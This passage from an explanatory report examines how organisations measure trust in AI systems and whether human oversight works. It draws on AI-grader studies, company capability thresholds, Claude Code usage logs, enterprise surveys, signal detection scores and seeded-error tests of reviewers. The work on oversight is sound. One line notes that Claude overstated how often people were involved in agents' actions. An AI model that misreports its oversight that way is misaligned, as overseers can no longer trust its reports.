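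Judgements about research are even less settled. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had AI models choose between the two proposals in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time. They estimated that a human would match them 77% of the time, so the sensible target is 77% rather than 100%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model covered a little over a third of the gap between guessing and a human judge. With 92 pairs, its true rate could be from about 50% to 70%. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

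This matters for benchmarks that use an AI to grade quality. FrontierCode's AI grader has an easier job than the models in *TASTE* because a maintainer has already written down what to look for. An organisation that asked an AI only whether work was "good" would have less reason to trust the answer.

The insurer never measured how often its auditors agree with each other. If each auditor is right on 97% of claims, a flawless system would match a single auditor 97% of the time, which is the score the insurer's system got. All 30 disagreements in the audit could therefore be the auditors' mistakes, in which case the clerks' checks would be unnecessary. But the system and the auditors could also share some errors, and then the system's true accuracy would be lower than 97%.

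To find out, the insurer could have two auditors work separately on the same 200 claims. It could also have a senior panel decide the 30 disputed claims and some undisputed ones, without knowing which answers came from the system. The undisputed claims should be included because two matching answers can both be wrong. If the two auditors agreed on only 90% of the claims, a 95% threshold would be close to the most any system could reach, and the managers would need a better measure before arguing with the clerks about the system.

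### When AI companies ask their own staff

AI companies also turn to expert judgement when their tests no longer distinguish one model from the next. They set thresholds in advance for when a model is capable enough to require stricter safeguards, and they need to know whether a model has passed them. Unlike the insurer's threshold, which gives the system more freedom when it passes, these thresholds give the company more duties, so the company has some incentive to find that its model falls short.

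One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reported on the model's testing, included an internal staff survey and examples of where the model fell short of the company's researchers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 stated that the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". By November, the automated tests were running out of unsolved tasks. Anthropic told METR that the next model, Mythos 5.2, solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work.

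For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), 101 research staff took part. In another poll, reported by the news site Infobae (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

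The same staff thought that people were still better at choosing research directions and judging the quality of code and data. Some described agents' output as "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it. Researchers can therefore value a system highly and still check its work. OpenAI published the answers as signs of how fast AI is changing its research, and a willingness to give up colleagues does not show whether a system meets any threshold.

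Users' opinions and experts' grades can also differ on the same exercise. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams of biologists 16 hours to work with the model on a demanding task. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without it. Yet experts have never given a report from such teams more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants were judging how much the model had helped them, not the quality of the reports.

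Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents on his blog, quotes those results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and objects to how Anthropic uses them. He calls its threshold decisions "a function of vibes" because the company gathers data, the numbers rise, and it then decides whether they have risen enough. He thinks most of the decisions have been right, but he complains that Anthropic does not state what result would have changed its mind, and a model cannot really pass or fail a threshold that nobody fixed in advance. He also worries that a company that compares each model only with the previous one may approve a long series of small steps that it would have rejected as one large step.

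Mowshowitz's main example is the threshold for AI research, which Anthropic had revised in August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic judged that using the model did not double the company's overall rate of progress. Mowshowitz points to an estimate that progress was 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28 that does not rule out a doubling. A few days earlier, METR had published an estimate of about 1.9 times, but for a later internal model. The day after the release, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

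Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because its policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. But a reader who saw only the first would have misjudged how close the company was. Staff judgement would be more convincing if, before testing the model, a company published the question, the number of people it would ask and the answer that would trigger the threshold. Asking outsiders with no stake in the release the same question would also help, since employees of a company about to launch a product are poorly placed to judge whether it should wait.

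## Usage records and company surveys

Programmers who use an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as running code, give it more freedom as they gain experience with it. Companies polled on how much freedom they give their AI report anything from almost none to a great deal, and the results of one series of polls swung by 19 percentage points in a month. Usage logs and company surveys differ partly because logs record what people do with a system, while surveys mostly record what managers believe their organisation allows. The insurer's managers would tell a pollster that their system settles routine claims alone, but its logs would show clerks reopening most of them.

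### What users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's AI, Claude. The most detailed records come from Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. By default, it asks for approval before each action, but users can switch on full auto-approval and can interrupt it at any time.

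Anthropic divides each Claude Code session into turns, which start when Claude begins to work and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

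Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, users move from approver towards observer as they gain experience, though they intervene more than an observer would. Some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, because a user who approves each step can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting. Many interruptions also have little to do with trust. In 32% of them, users were supplying missing context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

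The figures also compare different people. They cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions had therefore averaged about five a day, and people who disliked the tool had probably left by then. Some of the rise in auto-approval could come from cautious users dropping out rather than from users changing their habits.

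Approvals are weak evidence of trust too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of the requests they see and that their attention fades over time. A user who clicks "approve" without reading gives the agent about as much freedom as one who has switched the requests off, so the move to auto-approval may have changed oversight less than you would expect from the figures.

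Anthropic could also see individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Under the checking rule, people should check complex work more if it goes wrong more often, unless checking it also takes much more effort. Anthropic thinks it does, because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Both percentages are based on Claude's estimates and may be too high, because Claude tended to overstate how often people were involved.

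### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from two trends that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that AI models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. This would be a trust gap across a whole profession if users were holding back without good reason.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of a Claude Code turn, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that existing ones could already have done more alone. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3.

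Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is a poor measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and a bigger job takes a longer one. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but many turns are presumably short because the request was small, such as a one-line fix, and not because the user was holding the system back. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling, which suggests that turn length depends on who is using the product as well as on how much they trust it.

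A simpler explanation for the staff figures is that people need to step in less when a system succeeds more often. Interventions would have fallen even if staff had always relied on Claude Code the right amount. To show an overhang, Anthropic would need to know how many of the remaining 3.3 interventions were unnecessary, and it does not report this. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

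Anthropic compares the longest turns with an estimate from METR, the non-profit that had maintainers grade AI code. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is human working time and the 42 minutes are machine running time, and an agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable, yet concludes that people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

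The 50% success rate in METR's estimate is also a problem, because an insurer whose system got half of its claims wrong would be right to have clerks review every one. The estimate therefore shows how difficult a task a model can sometimes complete, not how much work a user should leave unchecked.

Default settings also affect the trend in auto-approval. Some new users may have wanted auto-approval from the first day but not known how to turn it on, and Anthropic accepts that part of the increase may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences. Newer data will be harder to interpret because a mode with fewer approval requests has become standard on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

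Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the claim, since it sells the product that people supposedly underuse. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments. The claim may still be true, and Anthropic published the rising interruption rate and a long list of limitations alongside it. But outsiders cannot inspect the underlying records.

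### An independent record of the same product

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs of work with coding agents. The Stanford team analysed the Claude Code sessions separately to compare them with Anthropic's.

| Measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
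| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% to 9%, rising with experience | 3.5% to 5.2%, stable over time |
| How often Claude stops to ask a question | More often than users interrupt | About 3% of turns, less often than users interrupt |
| Prompts after which the user objects to the result | Not reported | About 46% |

The last row matters most for trust. Users seldom stopped the agent while it was working, but they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after nearly half of their prompts. Interruptions made up only about a tenth of all objections, so counting them alone would make it seem that these programmers left the agent almost unsupervised.

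Users sometimes object for reasons other than distrust. An AI grader scored 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, so many objections were probably ordinary steps towards a result the user accepted. Some of the scrutiny was clearly about the work itself, since only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached the saved version of a project, and users deleted most of the rest.

Other figures suggest that some programmers check too little. Baumann and colleagues call a session vibe coding when the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. These sessions introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code themselves, but users objected about equally often in both. A scanning program counted the flaws and the projects may have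 differed, so agents may not introduce four times as many flaws as people on the same task. Still, programmers who left nearly all the writing to agents do not seem to have corrected them more to compensate.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that autonomy is outpacing oversight, while Anthropic concludes that autonomy lags behind capability. Both could be true of the same programmer, who might give an agent only small jobs and then fail to check the results properly. The Stanford sample is also biased, because people who publish their logs are early adopters and may work differently from a company's staff. The Stanford study does not confirm that users interrupt more as they gain experience, but it followed changes over time and did not sort users by experience.

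### The VentureBeat surveys

VentureBeat, a technology news site, has asked companies whether they would let an AI agent change code or systems in production (the live service customers use) with automated tests as the only check. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among respondents whose firms use autonomous agents, the share who already allowed this for some changes or were building towards it within a year was 75% in July and 56% in August.

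The August figure combines 32% who already allowed unreviewed changes and 24% who planned to. Another 42% expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. These percentages leave out firms that use no autonomous agents. Among all 140 respondents, 47% allowed unreviewed changes or planned to.

Plumb considers the fall a meaningful shift within the surveyed organisations, not just the result of different people answering. Final decision-makers on AI purchases rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August, but the share of them allowing or planning unreviewed changes fell from 88% to 61%. The change in job roles cannot explain the overall drop, because decision-makers were the more permissive group in July and having more of them should have raised the August figure.

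Other differences between the samples might explain it. The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the July and August surveys used separate groups rather than following the same companies over time. The share using OpenAI's built-in testing tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. Large organisations rarely change tools that quickly, so the August respondents probably differed from July's in ways that job titles do not capture.

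Both samples were also small. The July survey covered 108 companies, according to a summary by Renascence. Even if both surveys had been random samples, the true fall could have been anywhere from about 7 to 31 points. A fall is plausible, but its size is very uncertain, and Plumb acknowledges that the data do not show why companies became more cautious.

The surveys also give reviewers some reason to distrust test scores. Of the August respondents whose firms test AI before release, 61% had in the previous 12 months seen an agent or AI feature pass internal tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed. The share was about half in June and July.

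These figures count companies, not systems, so they don't measure how often tests are wrong. Suppose a company releases 20 AI changes a year and each has a 5% chance of passing its tests and then failing with customers. The chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, even though 95% of the releases cause no trouble. The insurer would also have to answer yes, although its system is well above its threshold.

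VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that, in the July survey, firms that had seen an agent fail were the most likely to be removing people from the process. These firms may be reckless, or they may release more agents, which would give them both more chances to see one fail and more to gain from reducing review. The share of companies that fully trusted automated tests nearly tripled between June and July, while the share reporting a failure hardly changed, so fewer failures do not explain the rise in stated trust.

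### Two surveys that appear to contradict each other

Two other surveys differ widely on how much AI already does alone. In one, the research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports that 54% to 59% of them, depending on the type of AI, said their systems could act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval.

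PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports on a May survey of 60 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Every wholesale firm in the survey, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let AI agents look up information but not act on it. None of the 60 companies fully allowed an agent to act on its own. Even if the 60 were a random sample, up to about 5% of such companies could still do so, by the rule of three.

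Much of the contradiction comes from differences in the surveys' questions. Vanson Bourne's five types of AI included robotic process automation, software that carries out repetitive office steps, which many firms could reasonably run without routine review. PYMNTS asked whether agents could act fully on their own, which is a high bar.

Other surveys show how much wording can change the result. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) reports a survey by Caylent, a cloud services company, in which 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents make changes in production "under specific conditions". The other 2% ruled it out whatever the safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports a survey of 603 business and technology leaders in which 6% fully trusted agents with core business processes. The same executive could easily allow changes under specific conditions without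 fully trusting agents. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, asked about decisions instead of companies and found that people verify 69% of the decisions that AI agents make.

The insurer's managers have a single policy, but it would put them on different sides of these surveys:

| Survey | What the figure measures | Result | How the insurer's managers might answer a similar question |
|---|---|---|---|
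| Caylent, in Campus Technology | Would allow agents to act alone under some conditions | 98% | Yes, below the payment limit |
| Vanson Bourne, in Help Net Security | AI can act without routine review, or finish a process without approval | 54–59% | Yes, for routine claims |
| VentureBeat, in Plumb | Some changes go live on automated tests alone, now or within a year | 56% of firms using agents | Yes, for small payments |
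| Dynatrace | Share of agents' decisions that a person verifies | 69% | A small share, by the official rules |
| Fortune | Fully trust agents with core processes | 6% | No, because they kept the limit |
| PYMNTS | Agents may act fully on their own | 0% | No, because large payments need approval |

None of the answers would show that clerks reopen most of the system's decisions. Even the managers' good-faith answer to Dynatrace's question would be wrong in practice.

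### Task risk and the choice of respondent

Task risk explains some of the remaining differences. VentureBeat asked only about certain changes, and the firms that already allowed them did so for specific low-risk agents. In the survey Fortune reports, 43% of leaders trusted agents with only limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or processes outside the core business. In Dynatrace's survey, business applications tended to involve more human review than infrastructure did, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026).

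Differences in risk also limit how far findings about Claude Code apply to other industries. A programmer can run the code, see whether it works and undo a bad change before anyone else sees it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible, and nearly half of all actions were in software. Anthropic warns that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take a lot of work. If a claims clerk refuses to use AI the way an experienced programmer does, the reason may be that mistakes in the clerk's job are harder to find and reverse.

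Survey results also depend on who answers. Vanson Bourne's respondents were managers describing their own teams, so the 54–59% shows what they believe is running. Technology executives, like those PYMNTS questioned, may know more precisely what access an agent has, but neither group does the daily reviewing. An executive can report that agents only look things up while an employee pastes their answers into a customer's contract, and a manager can report that a process runs unreviewed while a clerk opens every file.

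Managers often suspect that their staff check too little. Among Vanson Bourne's respondents, 45% believed that their people used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability. In a survey of more than 400 IT leaders by Kore.ai, which sells AI agents to businesses, 82% said that agents were taking consequential actions without proper human oversight, according to IT Brew's *AI enterprise deployment has governance, security concerns*. Both figures are respondents' impressions, which nobody compared with logs.

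Many of the surveys have a sponsor with something to sell. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found that companies need better monitoring. The automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey in Fortune. The questions may be fair, but specific answers about current practice deserve more weight than broad claims about what companies need.

### Permission without trust, and trust without permission

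**Stated trust** is how much people say they trust a system, and **granted permission** is the level of autonomy that the organisation's rules and settings allow. The two often differ. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) describes a June survey of 157 companies in which only 5% fully trusted automated tests, yet 34% already let low-risk agents make production changes based on those tests alone. At least 29% of the companies were therefore giving permission without full trust.

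The checking rule can explain what VentureBeat calls a paradox. A company can stop reviewing changes that rarely go wrong and do little harm when they do, even if it does not fully trust the test. It would be more worrying if companies stopped reviewing high-risk changes, or if they could not tell when a live system had started to fail. The June survey gives some reason for concern about the second, since only 23% of companies automatically checked whether their agents' answers were correct once the agents were in use.

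Companies can also be more confident than their controls justify. In a survey by Harness, which sells software for testing and releasing code, 74% of organisations were confident that their tests would catch a failure serious enough to affect the live service. Only 19% had a gate that automatically blocked every bad release. Without such a gate, a company may still release software after a test finds a fault.

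The insurer's managers have allowed clerks to leave routine claims unopened, but the clerks still open them. A survey of managers would miss this, and a log of reopened claims would not explain it. The insurer could ask managers and clerks separately whether a clerk may leave a routine windscreen claim unopened, then check the log for that type of claim. If managers say yes and clerks say no, either the clerks have not heard about the new rule or they do not believe it protects them. If both say yes and the clerks still open the files, the cause is something else, perhaps doubts about the system's accuracy or fear of an inquiry.

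## How to test whether reviewers have accepted a level of autonomy

If the insurer's clerks stopped reopening claims, their managers could not tell why from the log. The clerks might agree that routine claims need no second look, or they might have noticed that the managers had started reading the log. In the second case, the clerks would probably start reopening claims again once the managers stopped reading it.

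### Compliance and internalisation

Psychologists' standard terms for this difference come from *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958). In **compliance**, a person goes along with someone to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment. In **internalisation**, the person accepts the idea because it fits their own values. Kelman also described **identification**, in which a person goes along to keep up a relationship that matters to them. For example, a clerk might leave claims closed because she admires the project's manager, and start opening them again when that manager leaves.

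In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) describes how he tested the distinction. Black first-year college students heard one of four recorded interviews about the US Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker seemed to have power over things the students needed, one seemed attractive, one seemed credible, and one seemed none of these. The students then gave their own views on three questionnaires. The speaker could see their answers to one. For another, the speaker was on their minds but could not see their answers. For the third, the speaker was neither on their minds nor able to see their answers.

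Students who heard the powerful speaker changed their opinions when he could see their answers. Those who heard the attractive speaker changed theirs as long as they had him in mind. Those who heard the credible speaker showed a change on all three questionnaires.

The experiment measured opinions after a single recording, not over months of office work, but the insurer could borrow its design. In some weeks, managers would receive a report on each clerk's reopened claims. In other weeks, only an outside analyst would see the figures, without names. The insurer would tell the clerks which kind of week it was. If reopening stayed low in the named weeks and rose in the anonymous ones, the clerks would be complying.

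In Kelman's model, control over rewards and limits on choice tend to produce compliance, while expertise and trustworthiness tend to produce internalisation. In an earlier study by Kelman, schoolchildren with a strong incentive to support a view they disagreed with were the most likely to write in its favour, but children with more freedom changed their opinions more. Managers who rank clerks by how few claims they reopen should therefore expect fewer reopened claims but little change in the clerks' opinions. Publishing the full audit, including the 30 decisions the auditors disagreed with, is more likely to persuade them.

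Kelman adds that internalised behaviour is more flexible and varies more from person to person. A clerk who accepts the insurer's policy may still open a routine claim because a storm hit that town the night before. If all the clerks behaved identically, that would be a reason to doubt that they had accepted the policy.

### Signs that a manager could look for

| Sign of acceptance | How to check it | What could mislead |
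|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can say where the system fails | Ask clerks to rank claim types by error rate, and compare the answers with the audit | A clerk may know the 97% figure from a memo and nothing else |
| They check at the agreed rate, with no private re-checking | Look for searches in the policy database on claims that nobody reopened | Some searches have other purposes |
| Their overrides mostly correct real errors | Have auditors decide a random sample of overridden claims afresh | This measures skill as well as acceptance |
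| They behave the same when nobody is watching and after a visible mistake | Compare named and anonymous weeks, and follow reopening by claim type after a real mistake | Some extra checking after a mistake is sensible |

The first sign matters because people can't accept the reasons for a level of autonomy without knowing them. In the figures used earlier, the system is wrong on 1% of routine claims and 7.7% of the others. A clerk who can name the claim types with more errors has a reason to leave windscreen claims to the system. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Chandrasekaran and others that links the ability to predict an AI's behaviour with better judgement about when to rely on it.

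Private re-checking is easy to miss. A clerk who knows that the insurer counts reopened claims can look up the customer's policy in another program or keep her own spreadsheet. The official log would then show clerks approving the system's decisions without re-checking them, even though they were spending as many hours on review as before.

Even clerks who accept the policy may react to a visible mistake. If the system wrongly refuses a fire claim and a newspaper reports it, they might check more fire claims for a few weeks, then return to the agreed rate once an audit shows that the system is handling fire claims no worse than before. Clerks who had only been complying might take the story as permission to reopen windscreen claims too. Similarly, a violent case made the weaker bail judges stricter with unrelated defendants.

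### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 of the system's decisions, 30 of which are wrong, and each overrides 100. A dashboard would show a 10% override rate for both.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overridden, out of 30 | 25 (83%) | 3 (10%) |
| Correct decisions overridden, out of 970 | 75 (7.7%) | 97 (10%) |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 25% | 3% |
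| Accuracy after review, starting from 97% | 92.0% | 87.6% |

Team B would have done equally well by picking 100 claims at random. In the last row, an override is assumed to fix a wrong decision and to make a correct one wrong.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, gives a way to score the difference. The share of wrong decisions that a team overrides is its **hit rate**, H, and the share of correct decisions it overrides is its **false alarm rate**, F. These are the d and f of the checking rule. **Sensitivity**, written d′, combines them:

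d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

Z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For Team A, Z(83.3%) is 0.97 and Z(7.7%) is −1.42, so their difference, d′, is about 2.4. For Team B the two Z values are equal, so d′ is 0. As *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains, a d′ of 0 means that a detector cannot tell signal from noise.

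Team A can clearly tell good decisions from bad ones, but its overrides still lower accuracy by five percentage points. Errors are so rare that even a 7.7% false alarm rate produces three wrong overrides for every right one. The team's overrides are worthwhile only if a missed error does more than three times as much harm as a wrong override. For Team B, a missed error would have to do more than 32 times as much harm.

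### Seeing better, or being more suspicious

Team A overrides on too little evidence. In signal detection theory, the amount of evidence a team needs before it overrides is its **criterion**, c, calculated as −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]. A team with a high criterion overrides only when the evidence is strong. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility* explains that the best criterion depends on how good or bad each outcome is.

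If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a team with Team A's sensitivity does best by overriding only about 16 of the 1,000 decisions. It would catch about 12 errors, wrongly reverse about 4 correct decisions, and raise accuracy from 97% to 97.8%. If it overrode enough decisions to catch 95% of the errors, it would wrongly reverse about 220 correct ones. These figures assume that the evidence for right and wrong decisions follows two bell curves of equal width, which may be only roughly true of insurance claims.

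The two teams therefore need different remedies. Team A needs to know that errors are rare and that it should save its overrides for strong cases. Telling Team B to override less would also raise accuracy, but only because the team would be interfering less. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses planted errors to study AI models that review other AI output, makes the same distinction, because a reviewer's accuracy can change when it becomes better at detecting differences or just more inclined to flag errors.

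Accuracy can also stay steady while reviewers change how much evidence they require. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 online participants to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some got no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others got explanations or tools for weighing the evidence. Accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups. But participants who got recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was there, and the effect was largest when the AI also explained its answer. Those who got only the tools required about as much evidence as people working alone.

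Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their criterion was no steadier. None of them were professionals, so the result may not carry over to experienced clerks. It still suggests that the insurer should count wrongly paid and wrongly refused claims separately, because clerks could drift from one kind of error to the other over a year without changing their total accuracy.

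A low d′ can also result from the nature of the errors. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person can learn, from random errors, which do not. If nothing in the claim file indicates the system's remaining mistakes, no team can find them. The insurer could test for this by giving the same claims to its best auditors with no time limit. If the auditors also scored near zero, the clerks would not be to blame, and checking those claims would be a waste of money.

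### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Hit and false alarm rates do not show how a clerk reached her decision. If she approves a correct payment, she may have worked out the amount herself or simply taken the system's word for it. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking people to answer first, then showing them the AI's advice and letting them change their minds. They calculate two measures:

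- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both measures leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can infer reliance when the two already match. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also depends on a record of first answers, which lets researchers calculate how well someone would do if they combined their own information with the AI's optimally.

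Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the 16 test reviews so that it got half of them wrong. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%.

A self-reliance of 71.9% means that people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice (29.6%). The researchers took the self-reliance figure as a sign that people could recognise bad advice, but people were mostly reluctant to change their answers. Counting a switch to right advice as a hit and a switch to wrong advice as a false alarm gives a d′ of about 0.04. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the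 time, for a d′ of about 0.2. They told right advice from wrong a little better, but they still did not do clearly better with the AI's help than alone.

A reviewer can therefore score well on self-reliance just by being stubborn, or on AI reliance just by being gullible. How much a reviewer should rely on the AI depends on which of them is more accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) presents a model in which a general readiness to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate and can hurt when the person is.

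For a system as accurate as the insurer's, the main difficulty is collecting enough cases in which the system is wrong and the clerk is right. Suppose clerks working alone are right on 90% of claims, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. In 500 claims with first answers, the clerk would be wrong and the system right on about 49, but the clerk would be right and the system wrong on only 13 or 14. The insurer would need about 1,100 first answers to get 30 cases that measure self-reliance, and more if clerks and the system tend to fail on the same claims. Each first answer takes as long as a fully manual decision.

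The research behind these measures also comes from settings unlike the insurer's. In April 2026, Raees and Papangelis found that:

- 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices
- 7 simulated the AI
- most tasks had a fixed right answer and a yes-or-no choice about the advice
- 13 studies measured over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance, though the second is the insurer's main worry
- few followed people as their reliance changed over time

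The studies also define appropriate reliance differently. Suppose a clerk and the system are both wrong at first and the clerk then finds the right answer. This counts as appropriate reliance under one of the three schemes in the review and as "beneficial under-reliance" under another, while Schemmer and colleagues leave it out. The insurer would avoid the dispute by keeping the raw counts.

Asking clerks for first answers may also change the behaviour it measures. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", steps that make people think before they accept advice, among the few interventions that improved reliance. Clerks who have just worked out a claim themselves are probably more alert than they are in their normal work.

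### Seeded errors

In an ordinary month the insurer does not know which 300 decisions are wrong, so it cannot calculate a hit rate without auditing thousands of claims. Seeding known errors avoids that audit. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend the detection rate of seeded errors as a check for what they call fictional human oversight, where a reviewer is officially in charge but lacks the practical means to judge independently. They point out that when reviewers approve most output unchanged, the system may be very good or the review may be a formality. Theirs is a position paper and reports no trial of the method.

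The best seeds are the system's own past mistakes, because invented ones tend to be too obvious. Auditors can take mistakes from past audits, change the names and dates, and put them back into the queue. The mix of seeds should match the mix of real errors, so if about three-quarters of the system's errors occur in the riskier claims, about three-quarters of the seeds should too. The insurer also needs a set of decisions that auditors have confirmed as correct, to measure false alarms.

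Seeded errors belong where the agreed level of autonomy still requires people to check. For the insurer's clerks, this means claims that the system passes to them, payments over the limit, and the small random sample of routine claims. If clerks catch a seed among the claims they agreed to leave alone, they are still checking those claims. Most of those seeds should go unnoticed, so an auditor has to keep a list of them and stop each one before a customer receives the wrong payment or letter.

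The more seeded errors a test includes, the more precisely it measures the clerks' hit rate. If clerks catch 25 of 30, the hit rate is 83%, but the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 66% to 93%. With 83 of 100 the range is about 74% to 89%, and with 250 of 300 it is about 79% to 87%. Whether 30 is enough depends on the decision. On the insurer's figures, checking every claim is no longer worthwhile once clerks find only half of the errors, and even 66% is well above that. But 30 are too few to rank ten clerks, who would have seen three each.

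Planting many errors at once could distort the test, because reviewers seem to find more errors when errors are common. Planting 30 a month would raise the error rate from 3% to about 3.3%, while planting 300 in one month would roughly double it. It would be better to plant 30 a month for ten months, although the test would take longer.

Airport security has used a version of this method for years. Software inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, and screeners know that this happens but not when. The insurer should likewise tell its clerks that tests will happen but not when. Undisclosed tests would be hard to keep secret, and clerks who found out would have a new reason to distrust the managers whose figures they are supposed to believe. In some countries the employer would also need to agree the scheme with a works council.

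How managers use the results matters more than the announcement. If a missed seed counts against a clerk, she is safest reopening everything, and the test will widen the trust gap it was meant to measure. The insurer could report hit rates by team and claim type, tell clerks individually about the seeds they missed, and promise in writing to keep the results out of appraisals. If Kelman's model is right, clerks will otherwise do well only on the test.

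A missed seed is also a chance to find out what went wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as signal detection and list what a reviewer needs in order to do it. The right information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable way to do so. An insurer could apply this to each miss:

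| What the log shows about a missed seed | Likely gap | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The file did not contain the fact that revealed the error | Information | Add the missing document to the claim screen |
| The clerk never opened the document that did | Noticing | Put that document first, or give clerks more time |
| She opened it and approved the claim | Interpretation | Training with past errors |
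| She left a note of doubt but approved the claim | Authority or willingness | A clear rule on who may reverse a decision |

Gaube and colleagues add that testing whether human oversight meets legal requirements is still difficult because the criteria are hard to measure. A good score on seeded errors would therefore support an insurer's claim that its oversight works, but it would not show whether that oversight satisfies a regulator.

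### Rules for promoting and demoting a system

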